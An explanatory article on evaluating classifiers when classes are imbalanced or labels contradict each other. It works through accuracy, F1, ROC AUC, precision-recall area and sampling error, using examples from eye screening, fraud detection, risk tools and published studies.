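# Choosing evaluation metrics for classifiers trained on imbalanced and contradictory labels

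## What do accuracy, F1 and AUC measure, and how can labels contradict each other?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as eye photographs into "glaucoma" or "healthy", or card payments into "fraud" or "legitimate". Developers train it on labelled examples, where the label is the class that a person, an instrument or a later event assigned to the case. They then test it by comparing its outputs with the labels of examples held out from training. The result is usually a single number, such as accuracy, F1 or the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which people use to choose between models and to decide whether any of them is worth using.

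That number is hard to interpret when one class is much rarer than the other, as fraud and most diseases are, or when the labels contradict each other. Both conditions are common. Labels contradict each other when the same case, or two cases that the model cannot tell apart, have different labels.

### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

The positive class is the one users want the classifier to find, usually the rarer of the two. Its share of all cases is the prevalence, written π. Most classifiers give each case a score, which should be higher for cases more likely to be positive. The user picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every case that scores above it as positive.

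Suppose a clinic has 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show a disease, so π is 1%. At the chosen threshold the classifier flags 80 of the 100 diseased eyes, along with 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. The confusion matrix sets out all four outcomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Negative | 495 false positives (FP) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
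| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 495 / 9,900 = 5%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 575 = 13.9%
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 675 = 23.7%
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases = 9,485 / 10,000 = 94.85%

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one row of the matrix, so each concerns cases of a single true class. Precision is calculated from the column of flagged cases. A person with the disease cares about recall, while a doctor holding a flagged photograph cares about precision, the share of flags that are correct, which here is only about one in seven.

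F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The ordinary average of 80% and 13.9% is 47%, but the harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, give as the reason for using F1 that a model cannot score well if either precision or recall is poor. The formula leaves out true negatives, so if the clinic added 90,000 healthy eyes and the classifier labeled them all correctly, F1 would not change. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats this as an important flaw in a measure for clinical use.

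Accuracy counts every correct answer equally, whichever class it concerns. The classifier's accuracy is 94.85%, which is lower than the 99% a model would score by never flagging anything. That model would get all 9,900 healthy eyes right, and they make up 99% of the cases, but it would miss every diseased eye.

### The ROC curve, AUC and calibration

All five figures were calculated at one threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the 20 missed patients but cause more false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these trade-offs by plotting recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The clinic's current threshold gives one point on the curve, at a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 80%. The classifier's AUC could be high or mediocre, depending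 on the rest of the curve.

A ranking of six cases is small enough to work through by hand:

| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | positive | negative | negative | positive | negative | negative |

When the threshold is above 0.9, the classifier flags nothing and the curve is at the bottom-left corner. As the threshold drops past each case, a positive moves the curve up by one half and a negative moves it right by one quarter, because there are two positives and four negatives. The curve rises to 0.5, runs right to a false-positive rate of 0.5, rises to 1, and runs right to the far corner. The area under the first half is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and under the second half is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the AUC is 0.75.

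Counting pairs gives the same answer. The two positives and four negatives form eight positive-negative pairs. The positive at 0.9 outscores all four negatives and the positive at 0.4 outscores two, so six of the eight pairs are ranked correctly, or 0.75. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. A random ranking gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

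AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy and F1 also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags three of the six cases, one of them positive, so accuracy is 50% and F1 is 40%. At 0.35, it flags four, including both positives, and both metrics rise to 67%, while AUC remains 0.75.

A classifier can perform very differently in a clinic depending on its decision rule, even though its AUC stays the same. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, tested a glaucoma classifier on 800 photographs from a collection not used in training. Its AUC was 0.885. Under the decision rule they had fixed in advance, recall was 95% but the false-positive rate was 59%, so the classifier flagged most of the healthy eyes. At another point on the same ROC curve, recall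 was 70% and the false-positive rate was 10%.

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 are positive. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that even good calibration describes groups of patients rather than the uncertainty about any one patient.

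### Where contradictory labels come from

Accuracy, F1 and AUC are all calculated as if the labels were correct. If two identical photographs have opposite labels, even a good classifier that gives both the same score must disagree with one of the labels. Whether that disagreement should count against the classifier depends on how the contradiction arose, and above all on whether a correct label exists.

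Labels sometimes contradict each other because somebody recorded the wrong one. Sourav and colleagues trained their classifier on a public collection of 5,318 photographs from two eye hospitals in Bangladesh. Before training, they searched it for exact copies and found 464 groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis, 942 images in all, or 17.7% of the collection. In 167 of the groups, the same photograph appeared under both "glaucoma" and "healthy". An eye cannot be both, so a right label exists, but nobody could recover it from the files. The team had no other reference to consult, so they deleted the conflicting groups entirely.

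The 464 groups may not all be the result of clerical errors. Another 147 carried both "glaucoma" and "myopia", and one eye can have both conditions. The conflicts also clustered in the diagnoses that are hardest to tell apart, which looks more like disagreement between graders than misfiling. It was not reported how many people labelled the collection or how often they agreed.

An image can also have a wrong label but no duplicate that exposes the error. Finding such errors requires checking every image again, and people have done this twice for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the results. 11.1% of the original labels were judged wrong in one relabelling and 15.7% in the other, and the two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize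 Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) had estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten popular test sets. Careful people may therefore disagree about which labels are wrong even when a right label exists.

Annotators, the people who assign labels, can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people marking remarks as offensive or not. Both see "You're being ridiculous" on two occasions. One marks it offensive both times, the other marks it inoffensive both times, and each stands by the judgement afterwards. In another case, an annotator marks a different remark offensive, later marks it inoffensive, and on reflection rejects the earlier answer, which makes that answer an error by the annotator's own standard. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) makes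 the same distinction, treating different labels given for valid reasons as variation and labels given for invalid reasons as errors.

Chew and colleagues write the correct value for item j as μⱼ when a task has one shared truth. When a task has individual truths, they write the value for each annotator i as μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is that person's stable departure from the common reading. Digit recognition is plausibly a shared-truth task and judging offensiveness an individual-truth task, but many tasks fall somewhere between.

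Chew and colleagues tried both views on the VariErr data, in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, explained their answers, and reviewed the explanations two months later. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale). When it meant a label that its own author later rejected, errors varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). The definition therefore determined whether errors seemed to come mainly from hard sentences or from particular annotators.

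Annotators can also disagree because the instructions are vague or the data do not contain the answer. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish these causes from differences in personal values, drawing on a review of 132 papers and interviews with ten members of annotation teams. Vague instructions leave the right label undefined until someone makes them more precise. A photograph that is too blurred to read may have a right label that no annotator can determine. Managers often blame all low agreement on careless annotators, and in one case that Harvey and colleagues cite, managers refused to pay large numbers of annotators. High agreement does not prove that the labels are correct, since annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way.

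Labels can conflict even when no annotator is involved. Barreñada and colleagues model the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant from six predictors, including the patient's age, the tumour's size and the level of a blood marker. Even in the best possible model, two patients can have the same value for every predictor but different outcomes. If one tumour proves malignant and the other benign, both labels are correct. The values the patients share therefore correspond to a proportion of malignant tumours, such as 30 in every 100 patients, rather than to a single correct label.

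In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used survey data on American children from birth to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, from school suspensions to household income. Although they trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, most outcomes were hard to predict. Even on the easiest ones, this procedure usually did little better than a very simple one.

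A low score alone cannot establish that the outcomes are mostly luck. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), discussing an earlier prediction contest on the same survey, lists other explanations to rule out first: too little data, too narrow a range of models, unmeasured features and a badly specified target. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues more generally that error is "irreducible" only relative to the information available. A new scan or survey question might separate two cases that look identical today, and their labels would then no longer contradict each other.

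Labels can also conflict when different formulas generate them. Suppose a share trades at 100.0 at ten o'clock, 100.4 ten minutes later and 98.0 the next morning. The label for ten o'clock is "up" over ten minutes and "down" over a day. Researchers who predict prices from a limit order book, an exchange's running list of unfilled buy and sell orders, often face this problem. Comparing each price with the next one gives noisy labels, so they smooth prices over a chosen stretch of time, the horizon, as *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (2023) explains. *Towards Robust Representation of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021) plots one price series under several horizons, and the stretches marked as rising and falling differ between plots.

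Even when the horizon is fixed, labels can contradict each other because papers average the price differently. Some earlier work averages it over the whole horizon. *UQ-LOB* (2026), which forecasts cryptocurrency prices 5 to 15 seconds ahead, averages only the last ten price events before the horizon ends, and starts the horizon after a short delay because no trader can act instantly. If a price climbs for most of the horizon but drops below its starting point just before the end, the first rule can yield "up" where the second yields "down". Each label is correct under its own rule, and the choice of rule depends on how the forecast will be used. The same is true of the horizon, since a trader who will hold a share for ten minutes has no use for the one-day label.

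The last source matters when the labels are actions. In behavioural cloning, a model learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations, so the label for each situation is whatever the demonstrator did. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) gives the example of a driver approaching an intersection. The camera image is the same whether the driver is about to turn left, turn right or go straight, but the recorded action depends on the destination, which the image doesn't show. Giving the model the intended direction as an extra input removes much of the conflict.

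Besides a hidden destination, *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in personal style and equally good choices as causes of contradictory labels. In those cases several labels are right, and their average can be worse than any of them. If half the drivers pass a fallen tree on the left and half on the right, a model trained to minimise squared error learns to steer between the two paths and into the tree. It is unclear how often labels conflict in this way. Datres and colleagues found little such conflict in the standard simulated benchmarks for robots, where a model that outputs one fixed action per situation remained competitive.

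Predicting a human chess player's next move is a classification task with contradictory labels, because stronger and weaker players choose different moves in the same position. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) observes that, for this reason, no single model can come close to perfect accuracy across all skill levels. The best system in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) matched 55.9% of human moves, which would be a poor accuracy for reading handwritten digits but beat the previous systems in the comparison. Whether a position has a right label depends on the program's purpose. A program meant to win can treat some of the recorded moves as blunders, but one meant to play like a person should learn those blunders too.

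A score of 56% or 94.85% therefore means little unless you know what the labels are and what the model is for. Specialists also disagree about which score to use. When the positive class is rare, Liu and colleagues often prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to the AUC. The 2024 guidance on medical models rejects that advice and recommends the AUC together with a calibration plot and a separate measure of clinical utility. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* adds that a valid interpretation of a score does not by itself justify using the score to make decisions. This leaves open which comparison of outputs with labels, if any, shows whether a model is useful.

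## What does class imbalance do to accuracy, F1 and AUC?

The clinic's classifier flags 80% of diseased eyes and 5% of healthy ones. Suppose other clinics use it where the disease is more or less common, and both rates stay the same. The classifier then distinguishes diseased eyes from healthy ones equally well in every clinic, and its AUC stays the same. However, its accuracy varies with how common the disease is, and its F1 varies greatly.

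### One classifier at four prevalences

Bayes' rule gives the precision at any prevalence. Write r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Flagged positives make up a share πr of all cases, and flagged negatives make up a share (1 − π)f, so:

- Precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)
- F1 = 2πr / (πr + (1 − π)f + π)
- Accuracy = πr + (1 − π)(1 − f)

Calculating AUC requires the whole ROC curve, but only one point is known, and that point is compatible with any AUC from 0.76 to 0.99. The table uses 0.875, which is the area if the curve runs straight from the bottom-left corner to that point and then straight to the top-right corner.

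| Prevalence | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging | Precision | F1 | AUC | False alarms per positive found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 94.1% | 86.5% | 0.875 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 90% | 64.0% | 71.1% | 0.875 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 99% | 13.9% | 23.7% | 0.875 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 0.875 | 62 |

Precision falls sharply when positives are rare because a flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive by a fixed amount, r / f, which is 16 here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 16 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 16 to 999. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08% for half the flags to be correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of rare violence, estimates precision for a weaker tool with an AUC of 0.70. About 70% of its "high-risk" flags are correct when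 half the people assessed go on to be violent, but only about 10% are correct when 3% of them do.

If a classifier flags 80% of positives and 5% of negatives, its accuracy rises and its precision falls as positives become rarer. Accuracy is the average of recall (80%) and the share of negatives left unflagged (95%), weighted by how common each class is, so it approaches 95%. The classifier is more accurate than never flagging anything only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, which requires a prevalence above 1/17, or 5.9%. In *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, Camacho (2025) simulated a classifier on ten test sets of 1,000 cases with 1% positives. That classifier made between 112 and 135 errors on each set, while never flagging would make about ten.

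Much of a classifier's accuracy can come from class prevalence. Liu and colleagues trained random forests to predict which credit-card customers would default and which bank customers would respond to a marketing campaign. Average accuracy was 81.5% for defaults and 90.3% for marketing, with AUCs of 0.757 and 0.916. About 22% of customers in the first dataset defaulted and about 12% in the second said yes, so a model that never flagged anyone would be roughly 78% and 88% accurate. The random forests beat that by only about four points and two points. The marketing model's nine-point lead in accuracy is therefore no evidence that it is better. Its higher AUC does show that it ranks its customers far more reliably. Liu and colleagues still consider both models weaker than accuracy and AUC suggest, because both did much worse on the area under the precision-recall curve and the Matthews correlation.

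### Comparing F1 across datasets

The same classifier can have an F1 of 71% at one prevalence and 24% at another, so F1 scores from datasets with different prevalences are not a valid way to rank classifiers. The worse classifier can even get the higher score. For example, a classifier with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20% is worse than the clinic's on both measures, but its F1 is 73.7% when half the cases are positive, higher than the 71.1% the clinic's classifier gets at a prevalence of 10%.

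Artificially balanced test sets cause the same problem within a single project. Developers sometimes keep all the positives and discard negatives until the classes are equal. With 100 diseased eyes and 100 randomly chosen healthy ones, the clinic's classifier would raise about five false alarms, for a precision of 94% and an F1 of 86%. In the clinic, six flags in seven would still be false alarms. If the developers discarded negatives at random, recall and the false-positive rate carry over from the balanced test, and the formulas above then give precision and F1 at the real prevalence. But the false-positive rate is now estimated from 100 healthy eyes rather than 9,900, and at low prevalence a small error in that rate changes precision a lot.

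F1 also depends on which class is called positive, because it leaves out true negatives. If the clinic called healthy eyes positive and kept every decision the same, the 9,405 correctly cleared eyes would become true positives and F1 would rise from 23.7% to 97.3%.

### The threshold that maximises F1

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that, for calibrated scores, this threshold is half the highest attainable F1. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and the denominator equals the number of flagged cases plus the number of positives. Flagging one more case, with probability s of being positive, therefore adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. The fraction rises only if 2s is greater than its current value, F, so the case is worth flagging only if s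 > F/2.

The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best attainable F1, so it is 0.12 when the best F1 is 0.24, and it can never exceed 0.5. It doesn't account for the harm of a missed disease or a false alarm. It also depends on the other cases in the batch, so a patient's referral could depend on who else came in that day. Lipton and colleagues consider a case with a 10% chance of being positive. If all the other cases have lower probabilities, this case is flagged. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 50%, flagging all the others gives an F1 of about 2/3, so the threshold is 1/3 and the same case is not flagged.

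Suppose the scores carry no information, so that every case has the same probability π of being positive. Flagging c cases out of n gives an expected F1 of 2cπ / (nπ + c), which rises with c, so flagging every case gives the highest F1, 2π / (1 + π). That is 2% at a prevalence of 1%, but 67% when half the cases are positive, so an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set may mean that the model has learned nothing. When positives are rare and the scores are uninformative, accuracy is highest if the classifier never flags a case, whereas F1 is highest if it flags them all.

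Lipton and colleagues encountered this problem when tagging biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. They set each term's threshold to maximise the F1 averaged over all terms. For a few rare terms, such as "Platypus", the model no longer had the words that would have identified relevant articles. The best F1 for "Platypus" was below 0.0005, which put its threshold at about 0.0002, and the system attached such terms to more than a third of the test articles. This failure was not visible in the F1 averaged over thousands of terms.

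With few positives, chance can also lead to a poor choice of threshold. If an uninformative model's top-scoring case happens to be positive, flagging only that case gives a higher F1 than flagging everything, provided the dataset has fewer than (1 − π) / π² cases, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, that is 9,900 cases. A developer would then choose a very high threshold that fails on new data.

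Improving a model can lower its F1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* describes a test of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. There were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted. Correcting the probabilities left the ranking of patients unchanged but made accuracy and F1 markedly worse at the recommended threshold of 10%. More women exceeded the threshold, so recall rose and precision fell. A threshold of 10% means that doctors accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer they treat, and neither accuracy nor F1 reflects that judgement.

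### What AUC leaves out

AUC avoids the dependence on prevalence by averaging recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but most of that range may be irrelevant. If the clinic's doctors can re-examine only about 600 of the 10,000 photographs, they cannot use any threshold with a false-positive rate much above 5%, so about 95% of the range is of no use to them.

A second classifier might have a recall of 40% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 95% at 20%. Joining its points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.89, higher than the first classifier's 0.875. A clinic that chose by AUC would pick the second and find 40 of the 100 diseased eyes instead of 80, with the same number of false alarms.

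The false-positive rate is a share of the negatives, so it is a poor guide to workload. If 1,000 of a million card payments are fraudulent, a classifier that catches 800 of them at a 5% false-positive rate also raises 49,950 false alarms. Its AUC would be the same on a balanced sample with only a handful of false alarms.

AUC doesn't measure calibration. If every probability from the ADNEX model were divided by 100, its AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold, so none would be recommended for advanced surgery, even those who almost certainly had cancer.

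### The dispute over AUC

These omissions matter most where institutions use AUC to defend a tool in public. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick et al., 2023) examines risk tools used in American prisons, child welfare agencies and schools. One is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether people released from federal prison will be arrested again or returned to custody. Its risk categories affect whether prisoners can earn credits towards earlier release. In a report, PATTERN's developers called it "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were about 15% higher than the other tools' average.

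Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues object that the categories depend on cut-offs, which AUC does not evaluate. The department has moved the cut-offs several times, partly to reduce racial disparities, so choosing them is a matter of policy. Of the men in the training data whom the current version would have labelled high-risk for violence, only 35% were arrested again or returned to custody. The department also cited nearly equal AUCs across racial groups as evidence of neutrality. But two groups can have equal AUCs even when the same score corresponds to a different risk in each, so a shared cut-off may treat them very differently.

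They also show that a higher AUC does not always mean higher accuracy. In one example, two classifiers rank the same ten cases, five of them positive. The first has an AUC of 0.88 and the second 0.84, but at their best thresholds the first classifies eight cases correctly and the second nine.

Their attempt to convert AUC into accuracy is less convincing. They estimate that an AUC of about 0.77 with 15% positives, as in PATTERN's violence scale, corresponds to an average error rate of about 7.5%. That calculation assumes all possible patterns of error are equally likely, but real classifiers make some patterns of error more often than others. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, the lowest possible error rate at that AUC is about 14%, barely better than the 15% from never flagging anyone.

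Baker, Bosch and colleagues, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, reply that any measure used alone has most of these faults. Accuracy and F1 also ignore calibration and can conceal differences between groups. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite a Wisconsin system that predicted school dropout well but had no effect on graduation rates. Baker and colleagues answer that the system failed because of what schools did with the predictions, and that no other measure would have prevented this. They also object to treating accuracy as the standard that AUC must match, given how accuracy behaves when positives are rare.

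The reply also argues for AUC. Performance across a range of thresholds can matter because many tools inform people who apply different thresholds, and agencies may adjust thresholds later, for instance to make a tool fairer. Where only part of the range is relevant, Baker and colleagues suggest the partial AUC, the area under that part of the curve. The 2024 medical guidance rejects the partial AUC because the tolerable recall or false-positive rate depends on prevalence and on the other rate. It does agree that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for AUC).

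Baker and colleagues overstate some technical claims in their reply. They write that accuracy has no closed-form confidence interval, but accuracy on independent cases is a simple proportion, and textbooks give formulas for its interval. They also write that AUCs from different datasets "can be safely compared". Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, likewise defend the ROC curve as robust to imbalance, using simulations and a case study from biology. Changing prevalence alone does leave AUC unchanged, but datasets usually differ in other ways too. For example, adding six obvious negatives that score below all the other cases to the six-case ranking raises its AUC from 0.75 to 0.90, although the classifier ranks the original cases as before.

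The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues accept AUC as one measure among several, and Baker and colleagues consider it useful but not sufficient on its own. Gaudreault and Branco (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Performance Assessment for Imbalanced Classification*, also recommend several fundamentally different measures, based on experiments. The two sides still disagree about whether to choose a model by AUC before discussing thresholds. The critics are right to oppose this when the threshold or the workload is known in advance, as the clinic's two classifiers show, but AUC is a reasonable first comparison when many users will set their own thresholds.

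### Sampling error when positives are few

Any of these scores is an estimate from a limited number of cases, and rare positives make it a rough one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which is the typical size of its random error. With A for the AUC, n₊ for the number of positives and n₋ for the number of negatives:

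SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). These formulas assume a particular shape for the score distributions, but the standard error changed little when they tried other shapes.

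Consider a test set of 2,000 cases with 20 positives and an AUC of 0.85. Then Q₁ = 0.739, Q₂ = 0.781 and A² = 0.7225. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.13, 0.32 and 115.9. Their sum divided by 20 × 1,980 is 0.00294, and its square root is 0.054. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.96, which covers both a mediocre classifier and an excellent one. (Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print the formula with n₊ − 1 in both places, which would give 0.006 here.)

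The last term dominates, so the standard error is close to √((Q₂ − A²) / n₊) and depends almost entirely on the number of positives. Ten times as many negatives would leave it at 0.054, while four times as many positives would halve it. If half of the 2,000 cases were positive, the standard error would be 0.009.

This explains why people call AUC both robust and unstable under imbalance. When Camacho tested his simulated classifier on ten sets of 1,000 cases, its AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.86 with 30% positives, and from 0.77 to 0.89 with 1%. The 1% sets had only about ten positives each. Camacho concludes that AUC is unstable for such problems, but a set of a million cases with the same prevalence would give a very steady AUC. Having few positives makes other measures noisy too. A recall of 80% measured on 20 positives has a standard error of nine percentage points.

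The difference between two models' AUCs includes the sampling error of both. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.054 and the models are tested on separate sets of patients, the AUCs must differ by about 0.15 to exceed the usual 95% margin. Hanley and McNeil calculate that detecting a true difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 with 80% probability requires 176 positives and 176 negatives for each model.

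Testing both models on the same cases helps, because a test set that happens to be easy raises both AUCs. Hanley and McNeil give the correction in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). If the two AUCs have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their difference is 0.054 × √(2(1 − ρ)). Even with ρ = 0.9, a difference must reach about 0.05 to be statistically significant. Papers often recommend a model because of an improvement of 0.02, which would be significant only if ρ were above 0.98.

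Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, checked how often published improvements could be noise of this kind. They examined papers from a leading medical imaging conference in 2023, 126 of them on classification. The median test set had 500 images, and the median gain in accuracy over the next-best method was 0.01, which is five images in a test set of that size. Only 13% of the classification papers attempted a significance test. The estimated probability that the winning method was not really better exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers, and exceeded 30% in 58% of them.

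Those probabilities are estimates, because Christodoulou and colleagues lacked the papers' raw results and inferred from other data how often two models get the same images right. The conclusion held when they varied that assumption. They calculated that establishing an accuracy gain of 0.01 would take at least 4,000 images. Every image contributes to accuracy, and comparing AUCs would take even more images if only a few of them were positive.

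## Do precision-recall area, balanced accuracy or Matthews correlation solve the problem?

AUC does not measure how many false alarms a classifier raises for each positive it finds, and accuracy can be highest for a model that flags nothing. When positives are rare, people therefore often use other scores, mainly the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Each corrects at least one of these faults, but each also implies how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more positive, and that number may be wrong for the task.

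### Why people recommend AUPRC

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold. Software often estimates the area under the curve (AUPRC) as average precision, which is the mean of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at each positive case's score in turn. A perfect ranking gets 1. A random ranking gets about the prevalence, π, because a random flag is correct with probability π. An AUPRC of 0.3 is therefore far better than chance at a prevalence of 0.1% and worse than chance at 50%.

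The usual argument for precision-recall area over ROC area, which Liu and colleagues repeat in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, is that the false-positive rate divides false alarms by the total number of negatives, so thousands of false alarms can look negligible. Precision instead depends on the share of flagged cases that are false alarms. A common source for the advice is *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), which argues that readers of ROC plots draw the wrong conclusions about imbalanced data. Its central claim is about plots, but later papers cite it to support using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *VAE-Inf* (2026) does so when reporting AUPRC on tasks such as card fraud, where 0.17% of the cases are positive.

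The advice works for the clinic choosing between two classifiers. The second has the higher AUC, but it finds half as many diseased eyes as the first at the workload the doctors can handle. If straight lines join the known points on each ROC curve, the first has an AUPRC of 0.12 and the second 0.06, so choosing by AUPRC gives the clinic the right one.

### What AUPRC measures

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that AUPRC is better when positives are rare. They start by writing both areas as averages over the positive cases. Let t be the score of a random positive, FPR(t) the share of negatives that score above t, and P(score > t) the share of all cases that do, which they call the firing rate. Then:

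- AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]
- AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

The first formula holds because FPR(t) is the chance that a random negative outranks that positive. The second follows from Bayes' rule, since (1 − π) × FPR(t) / P(score > t) is the share of flags that are false at threshold t. π is constant for models tested on the same data, so the only real difference between the formulas is that the second divides by the firing rate, P(score > t). Few cases score above a high threshold, so a false positive near the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC much more than one further down.

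Six cases are enough to show the effect. The first row below has two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, and each of the other rows corrects one of them.

| Ranking, highest score first | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| − + − + − − | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| + − − + − − (upper pair corrected) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| − + + − − − (lower pair corrected) | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Either correction raises AUC by 1/8, because it puts one more of the eight positive-negative pairs in order. Average precision starts at (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.50. Correcting the upper pair raises precision at the first positive from 1/2 to 1, while correcting the lower pair raises precision at the second only from 2/4 to 2/3.

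McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that swapping a positive with the negative ranked just above it raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, and raises AUPRC by more the higher the pair's scores are. The AUC claim always holds, but the AUPRC claim has exceptions when AUPRC is calculated as average precision. Each swap raises the precision at that positive by its current precision divided by the number of cases ranked above it, so a lower swap can add more if precision is much higher further down the list. In the ranking − − − − + + − +, the lower swap adds 0.018 and the upper swap adds 0.017. Exceptions occur only when there is a run of false positives at the top, so the theorem is a sound guide when precision decreases down the list.

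Another of their theorems concerns fairness. Suppose the cases come from two groups and the model is calibrated for the group with the lower prevalence. As that group's prevalence approaches zero, the correction that would raise AUPRC most becomes certain to involve only cases from the other group. A calibrated model gives low scores to a group with few positives, so that group's cases rank low, where corrections add little to AUPRC. A developer who chooses models by AUPRC will therefore tend to favor improvements for the group with the higher prevalence.

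### How strong the evidence against AUPRC is

McDermott and colleagues simulated this process with two groups of equal size, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%, starting from an AUC of about 0.85. In one version, they took 50 steps, each time correcting the mistake whose correction most improved the chosen score. In a more realistic version, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways, kept the best result, and repeated this 25 times. When they optimised AUC, both groups' AUCs rose together. When they optimised AUPRC, the 5% group's AUC rose above the 1% group's, which fell in the shuffling version. Each group had only 200 cases in the first version and 100 in the second, so the 1% group had about two positives in the first and one in the second. Averaging over 20 random datasets offsets some of the noise from such small numbers, but the setting is still extreme.

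The effect was weaker on real data. The team trained models on four public datasets common in fairness research and tested whether those with a high overall AUPRC had a larger gap in AUC between groups, defined by sex or race, than those with a high overall AUC. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and matched the theorem where the prevalences differed more. Across the comparisons, the size of the effect correlated strongly with the difference in prevalence (0.905). None of the datasets had a prevalence ratio close to the simulation's five to one.

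They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better under imbalance, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it. The most common citation, used 144 times, was to a paper that recommends looking at the precision-recall curve but doesn't make the claim about the area under it. Readers can use the curve to find the precision at the recall they need, but they can't get this from the area, which averages precision over all levels of recall.

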